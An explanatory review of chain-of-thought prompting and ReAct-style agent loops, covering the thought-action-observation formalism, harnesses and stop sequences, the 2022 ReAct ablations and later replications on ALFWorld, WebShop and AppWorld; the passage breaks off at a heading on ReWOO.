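# Chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct-style agent loops: what changes when reasoning receives no observations

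## Reasoning-only prompting and the thought-action-observation loop

A large language model is a program that reads a prompt and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using numerical weights that stay fixed after training. In the early 2020s, researchers found two ways to improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers and receives no outside information while it writes. In a ReAct loop (the name joins "reason" and "act"), the model alternates between reasoning and issuing commands. Another program runs each command and adds the result to the text before the model continues.

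Chain-of-thought and ReAct transcripts look much alike because both consist largely of fluent deliberation. But every line of a chain of thought comes from the model, whereas some lines of a ReAct transcript come from a search engine, a database or a game and can contradict the model's predictions. This difference affects which tasks the model can solve, what kinds of errors it makes, whether a correct final answer means that it carried out the task, and what another model would learn from the transcript.

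### One task, done both ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put eight worked examples before the question for the model to imitate. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On a benchmark of such word problems, worked examples more than doubled the score of the largest models. Small models gained nothing because the chains they wrote were fluent but illogical.

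In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept the written reasoning and added a way for the model to act. Their vocabulary is now standard. A thought is text the model writes to reason. An action is a command that something outside the model executes, and an observation is the text that comes back. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with thoughts, actions and observations in order.

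One test bed for ReAct was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), the code for the method, includes demonstration trajectories for the game. In the abridged example below, a person wrote the model's part, which the model writes itself in a live run.

| Line | Kind | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Put a spray bottle on the toilet. You see four cabinets, a countertop, a toilet and so on. | Task and first observation | Environment |
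| I need to find a spray bottle. I can check the likely places, starting with cabinet 1. | Thought | Model |
| OK. | Fixed reply | Harness (the program around the model) |
| Go to cabinet 1. | Action | Model |
| A cloth, a soap bar, a soap bottle. | Observation | Environment |
| Open cabinet 2. | Action | Model |
| A candle and a spray bottle. | Observation | Environment |
| Take the spray bottle. | Action | Model |
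| You pick it up. | Observation | Environment |
| Now it has to go on the toilet. | Thought | Model |
| Put the spray bottle on the toilet. | Action | Model |

A reasoning-only attempt at the same task might go like this:

| Line | Kind | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Put a spray bottle on the toilet. You see four cabinets, a countertop, a toilet and so on. | Task | Environment |
| People keep spray bottles in bathroom cabinets, and cabinet 1 is as good a guess as any. | Thought | Model |
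| Take the spray bottle from cabinet 1 and put it on the toilet. | Answer | Model |

This is a sensible plan, and it fails, because cabinet 1 contains no spray bottle. More careful reasoning would not have saved it.

### The formal setup

Yao and colleagues describe an agent as something that holds a context and chooses an action. At step t the context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

that is, every observation and action so far. The agent picks its next action with a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. The actions come from a set A that the environment understands. For question answering, A had three members: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer.

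ReAct enlarges this set from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. Choosing something from L means writing a thought. A thought has no effect on the environment, so no observation follows it, and the context grows only by the thought itself:

- after a thought âₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)
- after an action aₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The "OK." in the first table fits this scheme, though it looks like an exception. Yao's code for the household game replaces the game's reply to each thought with "OK.", which keeps the format regular but adds no information.

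In this notation, chain-of-thought prompting is a special case in which o₁ is the question and every later move comes from L until the answer. Yao and colleagues built their chain-of-thought baseline by deleting the actions and observations from their ReAct examples. The methods differ in whether observations arrive between thoughts. The notation also implies that a ReAct agent spends much of its time reasoning without observations. If it writes ten pages before its first action, it is in the same position as a chain-of-thought model until it acts.

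### Computation and information

Thoughts are good at adding computation, which can help a model do more with the facts it already has, while observations can help by adding new facts.

A prompt asking for 47 × 36 contains everything the answer depends on. A model that must reply at once may get it wrong, while one that first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692 has split one hard step into easy ones. The coin puzzles of Wei and colleagues are similar. A coin starts heads up, one person flips it, another does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The question is about the state of an object, but the text fully determines that state.

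Theory explains why writing helps. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and that depth limits how many operations it can do one after another. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), T intermediate steps raise the number of possible serial computations to T, because each new token can build on the ones before it. How much this buys depends on the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input adds a clear new ability: recognising every pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. (Their result rests on standard conjectures about complexity.)

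The steps need to contain useful information, though. When Wei and colleagues had models write dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation, the models did about as well as with no chain of thought. This seems consistent with the theory, since a dot passes no intermediate result to the next step.

Now suppose that somebody has hidden a key in one of four drawers, each equally likely, and the model must name the drawer. Reasoning alone succeeds 1/4 of the time. It makes no difference whether the chain is ten words long or ten thousand, and a majority vote over a hundred chains does no better. Opening a drawer is another matter. With one look the model finds the key 1/4 of the time, and in the other 3/4 of cases it guesses among three drawers:

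| Looks allowed | Key found by looking | Key guessed among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | 1 |

With n drawers and k looks (k smaller than n), the chance is (k + 1)/n. With four drawers, the third look is enough to locate the object even if that drawer is empty, because only one drawer remains. The agent needs a thought to reach that conclusion, since it has to remember which drawers it has opened and infer from their being empty that the object is in the last one.

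Let X be the hidden state, C the prompt and W the weights. The model produces its thoughts T from C, W and random sampling that is independent of X, so P(X | C, W, T) = P(X | C, W). Someone who already had the prompt and everything in the weights would therefore learn nothing more about X from reading the thoughts. An observation depends on X, so it can change the probability of X.

Reasoning without observations can still draw on what the model's weights learned in training. If the model has learned that people keep keys in the top drawer 70% of the time, reasoning alone can succeed 70% of the time. This kind of common sense helps in the household game, since desk lamps tend to be on desks. But the weights hold old, general knowledge, which may well include where keys usually are but can't include where somebody put this one a minute ago.

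Experiments give decent support for the limit on thoughts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering) on factual questions without tools. One of them, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Another, gpt-oss-20b, got more questions wrong when it reasoned longer. On one benchmark, 95% of its new errors came from questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so the extra reasoning had mostly made it more likely to guess. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning short. That is what one would expect if more computation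 helps only until the model has extracted its stored knowledge.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, make the same distinction between "internal" and "external" computation, and tested it on 15 hard programming tasks at equal token budgets. Longer reasoning levelled off, as did drawing many independent solutions and using the real test suite to pick the best, which stayed at 86.7%. A loop that ran the tests and showed the model each failure reached 100% in all three runs. The result is striking at an equal budget, but programming isolates the effect of observation less cleanly than the drawers example. A program's text determines what it does on a given input, so the model could in principle have worked out part of what the test run returned without running it. Li and Shi concede something close to this. They say their information argument limits a channel but does not by itself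 limit quality, and they rest their case on the experiment. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports a milder finding for interactive agents, that more interaction *can* beat deeper reasoning at each step when the token budget is fixed.

A tool call does not always give the model new information. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* includes an example in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model sends the multiplication to a calculator, which returns 7,500, and then queries a database, which returns 5,200. The model could have worked out the first number from the user's question, but it needed the database for the second.

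### The harness and the stop sequence

A language model can only write text such as "open drawer 1", so another program, called the harness, has to read that text and carry out the action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". It describes a harness that builds prompts, processes the model's output, calls tools and keeps track of state.

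Yao's harness for question answering is about thirty lines of code. It sends the model the instructions, example trajectories and the question, and prompts it for the first thought. The model writes a thought and an action. The harness separates the two, runs the action against Wikipedia, appends the real result under the label "Observation 1", and prompts for the second thought. If the model has not finished after seven rounds, the harness submits an empty answer.

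All the examples in the prompt in Yao's code show an observation after each action, and a model that continues text will continue that pattern too. Without intervention, it writes the action, the observation label and a plausible search result of its own, then reasons from that result. This is a fabricated observation, a tool result that the model states although no tool returned it. To prevent it, the harness sets a stop sequence, a string at which the model's writing halts. Here the string is the observation label for the current round. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation*, from the company that runs a large platform for sharing models, demonstrates the problem with a question about the weather in London. The model makes up the weather unless a stop sequence halts it after the request, which lets the programmer run the weather function and insert the result.

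In the setup above, a fabricated observation is a member of L that looks like an oₜ. It adds no information about the world, but the model relies on it in later thoughts as if it did.

### From prompted loops to trained ones

In 2022 developers did all of this through prompting. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), they began moving towards training in 2023, partly because long prompted loops were slow, expensive and brittle. Developers now use trajectories as training data in two main ways.

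Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the text of recorded examples. Yao and colleagues tried this on a small scale, training smaller models to reproduce 3,000 trajectories that had ended in a correct answer, including the observations. It is debatable whether a model should learn to write observations, and developers can exclude them with a loss mask, which marks the tokens the model is trained to predict. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model acts, the environment returns an observation, a rule scores the outcome, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The observations usually follow the model's own actions, including its mistakes, rather than someone else's recorded actions, so the model has a chance to learn how to recover from its errors. Hu and colleagues write that fixed training examples often fell short on error recovery,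 exploration and adapting over long tasks, and that research has therefore turned increasingly to reinforcement learning since 2024.

Current models rarely need example trajectories in the prompt to run the loop because they have a native format for tool calls. The newer ones also reason between calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude emits a structured request and stops, the developer's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. For some common tools, such as the command line and the text editor, Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use the tools' exact formats, and it advises developers to use these tools rather than homemade equivalents.

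A recent run shows how little the basic loop has changed. In *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), an Anthropic notebook whose examples now run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a user asks whether to move an outdoor dinner in Paris indoors. The model thinks that it should check the weather, calls the weather tool, and receives 65 degrees and rain. It then thinks again, notes that it has current conditions but no forecast, and recommends moving indoors. The user's message told it to work out what to check, use the tool, and then give a recommendation, and Albert notes that a bare question about the weather usually leads straight to the tool call, with no thinking first. But the prompt contained no example trajectory for the model to imitate. The tool looks the city up in a short table of made-up values, which the model could not have known from the result. The result still counts as an observation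 because it came from the tool and the model did not write it.

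## The 2022 ReAct experiments and a later test of their claims

If thoughts mainly add computation and observations mainly add information, an agent without thoughts should fail differently from an agent without observations. Yao and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures what changes. On two question-answering benchmarks, they removed the observations in one condition and the thoughts in another. On two interactive tasks, they removed only the thoughts. In 2024, a second group tested newer models on one of the interactive tasks and concluded that the thoughts had contributed very little. Later experiments only partly support that conclusion.

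### Four prompts from one set of trajectories

All the question-answering prompts came from human-written trajectories, six for one benchmark and three for the other. More examples did not help. Yao and colleagues deleted parts of these trajectories to make three comparison prompts.

| Prompt | Thoughts | Actions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Kept | Kept |
| Act | Deleted | Kept |
| Chain of thought | Kept | Deleted |
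| Standard | Deleted | Deleted |

For one example question, the model must find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In the ReAct version, the model writes a thought planning the search. The first search returns a general sentence about the orogeny, and a lookup of "eastern sector" leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" is ambiguous, and a narrower one gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The Act version has the same searches and results without the thoughts. In the chain-of-thought version, the model states without searching that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and that these rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

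Deleting the actions and observations also meant rewriting the thoughts as a self-contained argument, because a thought such as "I need to search Colorado orogeny" makes no sense where there is nothing to search. Facts that had come from Wikipedia were now stated from memory. This fairly represents reasoning-only prompting on factual questions, but it also gives the model several demonstrations of stating facts without checking them, which may have raised the rate of invented facts.

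The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two or more Wikipedia passages, and the claims came from FEVER, where the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell. The model received only the question or claim, not the passages. Under the ReAct and Act prompts, it could use the search, lookup and finish actions. A search returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with the requested name, or five similar page titles if no such page exists. A lookup returns only the next sentence on the page that contains a given string.

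Yao and colleagues deliberately made these tools much weaker than the search systems of the time because they wanted the model to find things by reasoning about what to look for. They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters that is no longer in service.

### Scores on factual questions

| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 57.1 |
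| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the vote as back-up | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as back-up | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia did not raise the score. Chain of thought beat ReAct by two points, and so, by a little less, did the standard prompt with no reasoning at all. On FEVER both prompts with observations beat both prompts without them. Yao and colleagues explain the difference by the nature of the claims: a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail, so it pays to have the exact fact. Thoughts helped a little on both benchmarks, with ReAct about two points above Act. (ReAct did best of the four once they fine-tuned smaller models.)

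The HotpotQA result is weaker evidence against the value of observations than it appears, because a model of PaLM's size has already learned a good deal of Wikipedia and the search tool often returned nothing useful. The benchmark also penalised some answers based on correct observations. One question asks about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was compiled. Of the four prompts, only ReAct found the current figure, which did not match the outdated reference answer.

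Majority voting gives a sense of how well the model could answer from memory. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per question, with some randomness so that the chains differed, and took the most common answer, which is the one the model recalled most consistently. Without any searches, this scored 60.4% on FEVER, almost the same as ReAct.

The 2022 experiments also combined ReAct with a majority vote over sampled chains of thought, using two back-off rules. Under the first, the model starts with ReAct and switches to the vote if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. These limits ruled out few correct answers, since only about 1% of the trajectories that ended correctly had needed that many steps. Under the second, the model starts with the vote and switches to ReAct, which searches Wikipedia, if the leading answer has fewer than half the votes (10 or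 fewer out of 21). Starting with ReAct gave the best HotpotQA score, 35.1, and starting with the vote gave the best FEVER score, 64.6. Both combinations matched the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

The best combination scored 1.7 points higher than voting alone on HotpotQA and 4.2 points higher on FEVER. These gains are modest, but it is sensible to have the model search when its sampled answers disagree and fall back on its own knowledge when the search fails. Yao and colleagues list scores of 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER for specialised systems trained on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples, respectively.

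### How the two methods failed

Methods with similar scores can make very different mistakes. Yao and colleagues sampled 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones for each method, and labelled them by hand. The first two columns of figures below give their results for the wrong answers. The last two give these results multiplied by each method's overall failure rate, 70.6% for chain of thought and 72.6% for ReAct, to estimate how often each problem occurred across all questions.

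| Cause of failure | Chain of thought, % of failures | ReAct, % of failures | Chain of thought, est. % of all questions | ReAct, est. % of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Reasoning error | 16 | 47 | 11 | 34 |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23 | – | 17 |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 28 | 29 | 20 | 21 |

The 56% is the share of chain-of-thought failures that involved hallucination, though people often quote it as the hallucination rate for all attempts. The model also reached the right answer by way of something false in 14% of chain-of-thought successes, against 6% for ReAct. Across successes and failures, about 44% of chain-of-thought attempts contained something invented, compared with about 2% of ReAct attempts. These figures are rough, because a share of 56% in a sample of 50 has a margin of error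 of about 14 points either way, but sampling error could not plausibly account for the gap between the two methods.

Reasoning errors, however, were about three times as common with ReAct. In many of them, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect that this came partly from greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token and so has no randomness to break a loop. Useless searches accounted for about another quarter of ReAct's failures and tended to derail the reasoning that followed.

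So, as the argument about information predicts, the model stopped making up facts it could look up once it received observations. The observations didn't make it any better at deciding what to look up or what to do after an empty result. Exact match also understated the accuracy of both methods. Counting the differently worded answers as correct would bring each to nearly 50%, with neither clearly ahead.

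### Removing the thoughts from interactive tasks

In ALFWorld, the household text game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with Act, which also receives observations but leaves out the thoughts. They did not test a reasoning-only prompt, which would have little chance of succeeding for the same reason as in the spray bottle example.

For each of ALFWorld's six types of task, people annotated three trajectories with occasional thoughts that broke down the goal, marked when a subgoal was complete, stated the next one, or gave a common-sense guess about where an object might be. Each prompt contained two of the three trajectories, in either order, so there were six possible prompts per task type and six trials over the 134 test games.

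| Method | Best trial (%) | Average of six trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71 | 57 |
| ReAct-IM | 53 | 48 |
| Act | 45 | Not reported |

ReAct's worst trial, at 48%, beat Act's best. In one game that Yao and colleagues print, the Act agent looked at a sink that held no pepper shaker and then kept trying to take the pepper shaker from it. The observation was in its context, but without a thought stating that the shaker wasn't there, the agent did not use it.

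The gap between 71% and 45% probably overstates the effect, though. Yao and colleagues also give each method's best score on each type of task. These scores average about 76% for ReAct and 64% for Act when weighted by the number of games, so they must come from different trials. Since each task type has its own examples, a developer could choose the best pair for each type, and the advantage of thoughts would then be 12 points rather than 26. ReAct's advantage is clearer in the averages across trials, which avoid this kind of selection. Its relative gain over Act averaged 62%, which puts Act's average at around 35%.

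ReAct-IM tests whether the content of the thoughts matters. It imitates Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics method whose "monologue" consisted mostly of feedback from the environment. People re-annotated the same trajectories with frequent thoughts that only broke down the current goal and named the current subgoal. They left out thoughts about whether a subgoal was complete, what came next and where objects usually are. The resulting agents often lost track of their progress and searched in unlikely places. ReAct did better on five of the six task types, all except tasks that involve cleaning something. This is decent evidence that the thoughts' content matters, at least for PaLM.

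WebShop has 1.18 million real products, and the agent must buy one that fits an instruction, such as a request for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. With one example in the prompt, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 instructions and Act for 30.1%. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%. ReAct's useful thoughts connected the instruction to details on a noisy product page. In one, the agent judged that a bench measuring 39 by 18 by 18 inches could count as "space-saving".

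In another demonstration, a person edited the model's thoughts during a failing ALFWorld run, deleting a hallucinated sentence from one and adding hints to another. The model then completed the task. This bears on whether thoughts steer the agent's actions or merely accompany them, but it is a single case, and the hints added the person's own knowledge. It shows only that editing a thought can change the actions that follow.

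### Rewriting the thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, re-examined the ALFWorld prompts to find which feature of the example trajectories was responsible for ReAct's results. Using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, they changed the position of the thoughts, then their content, and then how closely the example tasks resembled the task the model had to do.

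| Variant | What it does to the examples |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Merges all the thoughts into one plan at the start, followed by actions and observations |
| Anonymised chain of thought | Does the same, but writes "the object" and "the desired location" in place of names |
| Placebo | Replaces every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step |
| Order | Reverses the order of the statements within the thoughts |
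| Failure | Drops the thoughts and adds two invalid actions, to which the game replies that nothing happens |
| Explanation | Adds the invalid actions, and after each a thought about why nothing happened |

The name "chain of thought" is misleading here, because the agent still plays the game move by move. Verma and colleagues say in their appendix that each variant changes only the examples, and that the interaction with the simulator comes directly from Yao's code. Agents in every variant therefore received an observation after each action, so the study doesn't test the value of feedback. It challenges Yao and colleagues' claims about where thoughts should go and what they should contain.

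*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the journal version of the study, added an Act baseline. It reported the following success rates on ALFWorld, in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Chain of thought | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
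| Anonymised chain of thought | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failure | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Explanation | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

The 2024 version has slightly different figures for GPT-4, with 23.3% for ReAct, 43.3% for a single plan and 50% for the Failure prompt. From results like these, Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the close similarity between the examples and the task, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contain.

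On placing, the evidence is fairly good. A single plan at the start beat interleaved thoughts by between 11 and 19 points for the three OpenAI models. Opus did worse with the single plan, but by only four games out of 60. (The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, the other two just 60 to save money, and 60 games leave a margin of error of up to 13 points either way.)

The evidence for the claim about content is weaker. Placebo thoughts cut Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that content barely matters. The 2024 version gives GPT-3.5 Instruct a ReAct baseline of 44.7%, which the journal version raises to 50.7% without changing the scores for the variants. All four changes to the content lower that model's score relative to the later baseline. By that measure, two models did somewhat better with placebo thoughts and two did clearly worse.

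GPT-4's result with the Act prompt is the most troubling one for defenders of ReAct. The model won 42 of 60 games with no thoughts in the prompt and 16 with them. Its next best result came from the Failure prompt, which also contains no thoughts as printed in the 2024 appendix. Bhambri and colleagues print a run that suggests how thoughts can hurt performance. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The agent found the pencil, then reasoned that shelf 1 was empty and it therefore needed another shelf. It rejected shelf 2 because there was already a mug on it. After more reasoning like this, it concluded that the room might not accept the pencil anywhere. Every observation was accurate, but the agent's reasoning led it away from a simple action that would have worked, and it succeeded when it had a single plan at the start.

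Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with reasoning. The Claude models scored zero on the original ReAct prompt until Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%, a bigger change than any they got by moving or rewriting the thoughts in its prompt.

### How much the examples matter

Verma and colleagues found their largest effects when they changed the example tasks. With two examples from a different type of task, every model fell to between 0 and 7%. With one matching and one mismatched example, three of the four models did worse or stayed the same, and Opus rose slightly to 60%. They take this as a sign that the models retrieve and imitate a pattern from the prompt and do little planning of their own.

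Part of the collapse has a more mundane explanation. The ReAct prompt for ALFWorld doesn't list the available commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. Verma and colleagues paired heating tasks with examples of putting things down, cleaning tasks with examples of cooling, and so on. In five of their six pairings, the examples would never show the command the task requires. A model could reason well and still not know how to tell the game to heat an egg. As with the unopened drawer, the model lacks information it needs, and the game's reply to an invalid command gives little help in guessing the right one.

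It can't be the whole explanation, though, because some failures look like real trouble with generalising. Heating tasks end with the agent putting the object somewhere, so heating examples contain everything that a plain "put" task requires. Yet when GPT-3.5 Instruct had only heating examples, its success rate on "put" tasks fell from 18% to zero. When it had examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

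Another variant replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% and GPT-4 from 26.7% to 10%, while the other two models lost only a few points. A mistake in the printed prompt could account for some of this. A find-and-replace that turned "pen" into "ballpointpen" also changed the command to open a refrigerator into "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". If the models received the same text, any model that copied the example would have issued a command the game does not recognise.

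On WebShop, Bhambri and colleagues found success rates below 10% for every model with every prompt, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 40% for ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues sampled new instructions at random and suggest that these no longer resembled the example in the prompt. They may be right, but the scores are too low to rank the prompts. GPT-4 succeeded on two of 50 instructions with ReAct (4%) and four of 50 with Act (8%).

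### Results on newer models

GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in the Arizona State experiments, both with and without thoughts. It wrote justifications before its actions, so the harness could not parse its output. Bhambri and colleagues chose to use the same parser for every model. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on the same 134 games and got between 76% and 93%, so the zero came from formatting.

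Kim and colleagues cite Verma and colleagues and agree that ReAct's thoughts can do harm, but explain the harm differently. They think the thoughts focus too much on the next action and fail to take account of what the agent has already seen. One of their agents, looking for a bar of soap, took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then decided to search the same cabinet again. Kim and colleagues compared ReAct with three alternatives: no thoughts, a single plan before the first action, and a reflection before every action on where the agent stands in relation to its goal. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, repeated most of the comparison on newer models. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld in per cent.

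| Study and model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | Reflection on state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o | 67.2 | 85.1 | – | 93.3 |
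| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 81.3 | – | 86.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6 | 84.3 | – | 86.6 |

Thoughts helped in all seven rows, which supports Yao and colleagues. GPT-4's better results with the Act prompt now look like an exception, perhaps due to the details of that prompt. One plan at the start did as well as or better than thinking throughout, which supports Verma and colleagues on where thoughts should be placed. This may be specific to ALFWorld, where the general plan rarely has to change. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% with a single plan, though the larger models showed almost no difference there either.

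The last column is the best evidence that the content of thoughts matters. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate doubled when its thoughts described its situation instead of its next move. This is slightly at odds with the 2022 ReAct-IM result, where thoughts confined to the current goal did worse than free ones. However, ReAct-IM's thoughts left out whether a subgoal was complete, while the newer reflections track progress towards the goal.

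Kim and colleagues also measured the influence of thoughts directly. They stopped a Llama 3.1 8B agent just after it had opened a microwave, gave it different thoughts, and recorded the probability of each possible next action. With no thought, it mostly favoured the correct action, heating the apple, but other actions had a fair chance. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and a mistaken one shifted it to unsuitable ones. Over all 134 games, thoughts reduced the average entropy of the next action, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 1.23 to 0.30. If the logarithm is the natural one, this is equivalent to going from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one. Thoughts make the agent more decisive whether or not they are correct, which would explain why Kim and colleagues found some games that only the agent with thoughts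 won and others that only the agent without them won.

Liu and colleagues also tested harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent operates the apps by writing code and receives error messages when something goes wrong. Removing the thoughts cut GPT-4o's success rate on the normal tasks from 48.8% to 17.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 60.1% to 47.0%. Qwen3.5-9B lost only three percentage points, but its success rate with ReAct was already low, at 17.3%.

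A payment task shows why the small model gained so little. The model called an app without logging in and got an authorisation error. With ReAct, it then switched between unauthorised requests, malformed logins and pages of documentation until it ran out of steps. Liu and colleagues' own method adds a separate check for missing prerequisites after a failure, and makes any missing prerequisite the next goal. Here the check identified the missing login, and the agent finished the task. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the method raised Qwen3.5-9B from 8.6% to 30.7% with the same kinds of observation.

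Reflections on state and goal did not help everywhere. On those harder AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.7% with reflections, down from 56.1% with ReAct. In one normal task, Qwen3.5-9B with reflections sent someone $13 instead of requesting it.

Any one of these scores is weak evidence on its own, and comparisons within a study are much more informative than comparisons between studies. The two studies of GPT-4o both report that ReAct succeeded in 114 of 134 games, but their results for the agent without thoughts differ by 12 games, which is as large as the entire benefit of thinking that Kim and colleagues found. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ReAct score of only 61% on ALFWorld with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the Qwen3.5-9B that scored 81.3% in Liu and colleagues' study. It has no ReAct scores for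 Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, because both kept producing commands the game could not parse.

Results outside text games are similarly mixed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) removed a scratchpad for thoughts from an agent system that solves abstract visual puzzles. The share of puzzles it solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 57.5% to 51.75%, and its costs fell by 32%. A chain-of-thought baseline solved 30%. The system therefore kept most of its advantage without the scratchpad, but it also splits the work among specialised roles and runs code to check its answers, so that advantage can't be attributed to feedback alone.

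*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus controlling simulated bodies, with and without thinking before each action. Thinking improved perception and planning but worsened low-level movement control, possibly because long deliberation interfered with simple actions.

Thoughts can also stop an agent from making an observation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent did worse with explicit thinking than without it. In one, the agent did a calculation in its thoughts and gave a confident wrong answer, when without thinking it would have run code. In another, a strong prior belief led it to write a search query that looked for confirmation, where a neutral query had found the answer in a single call. In a third, it reasoned that an online document was probably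 inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. Act-style agents are less exposed to this because they produce no thoughts that could lead them to skip an observation.

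## Planning every tool call before seeing any result

In ALFWorld, planning once at the start often worked as well as thinking between actions, but the agents still saw the game's reply before choosing each move. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) went further in *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation") and had the model choose every tool call before seeing any result. Their main aim was to save the money a ReAct loop spends on repeatedly sending the model the same text.

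### A two-hop question

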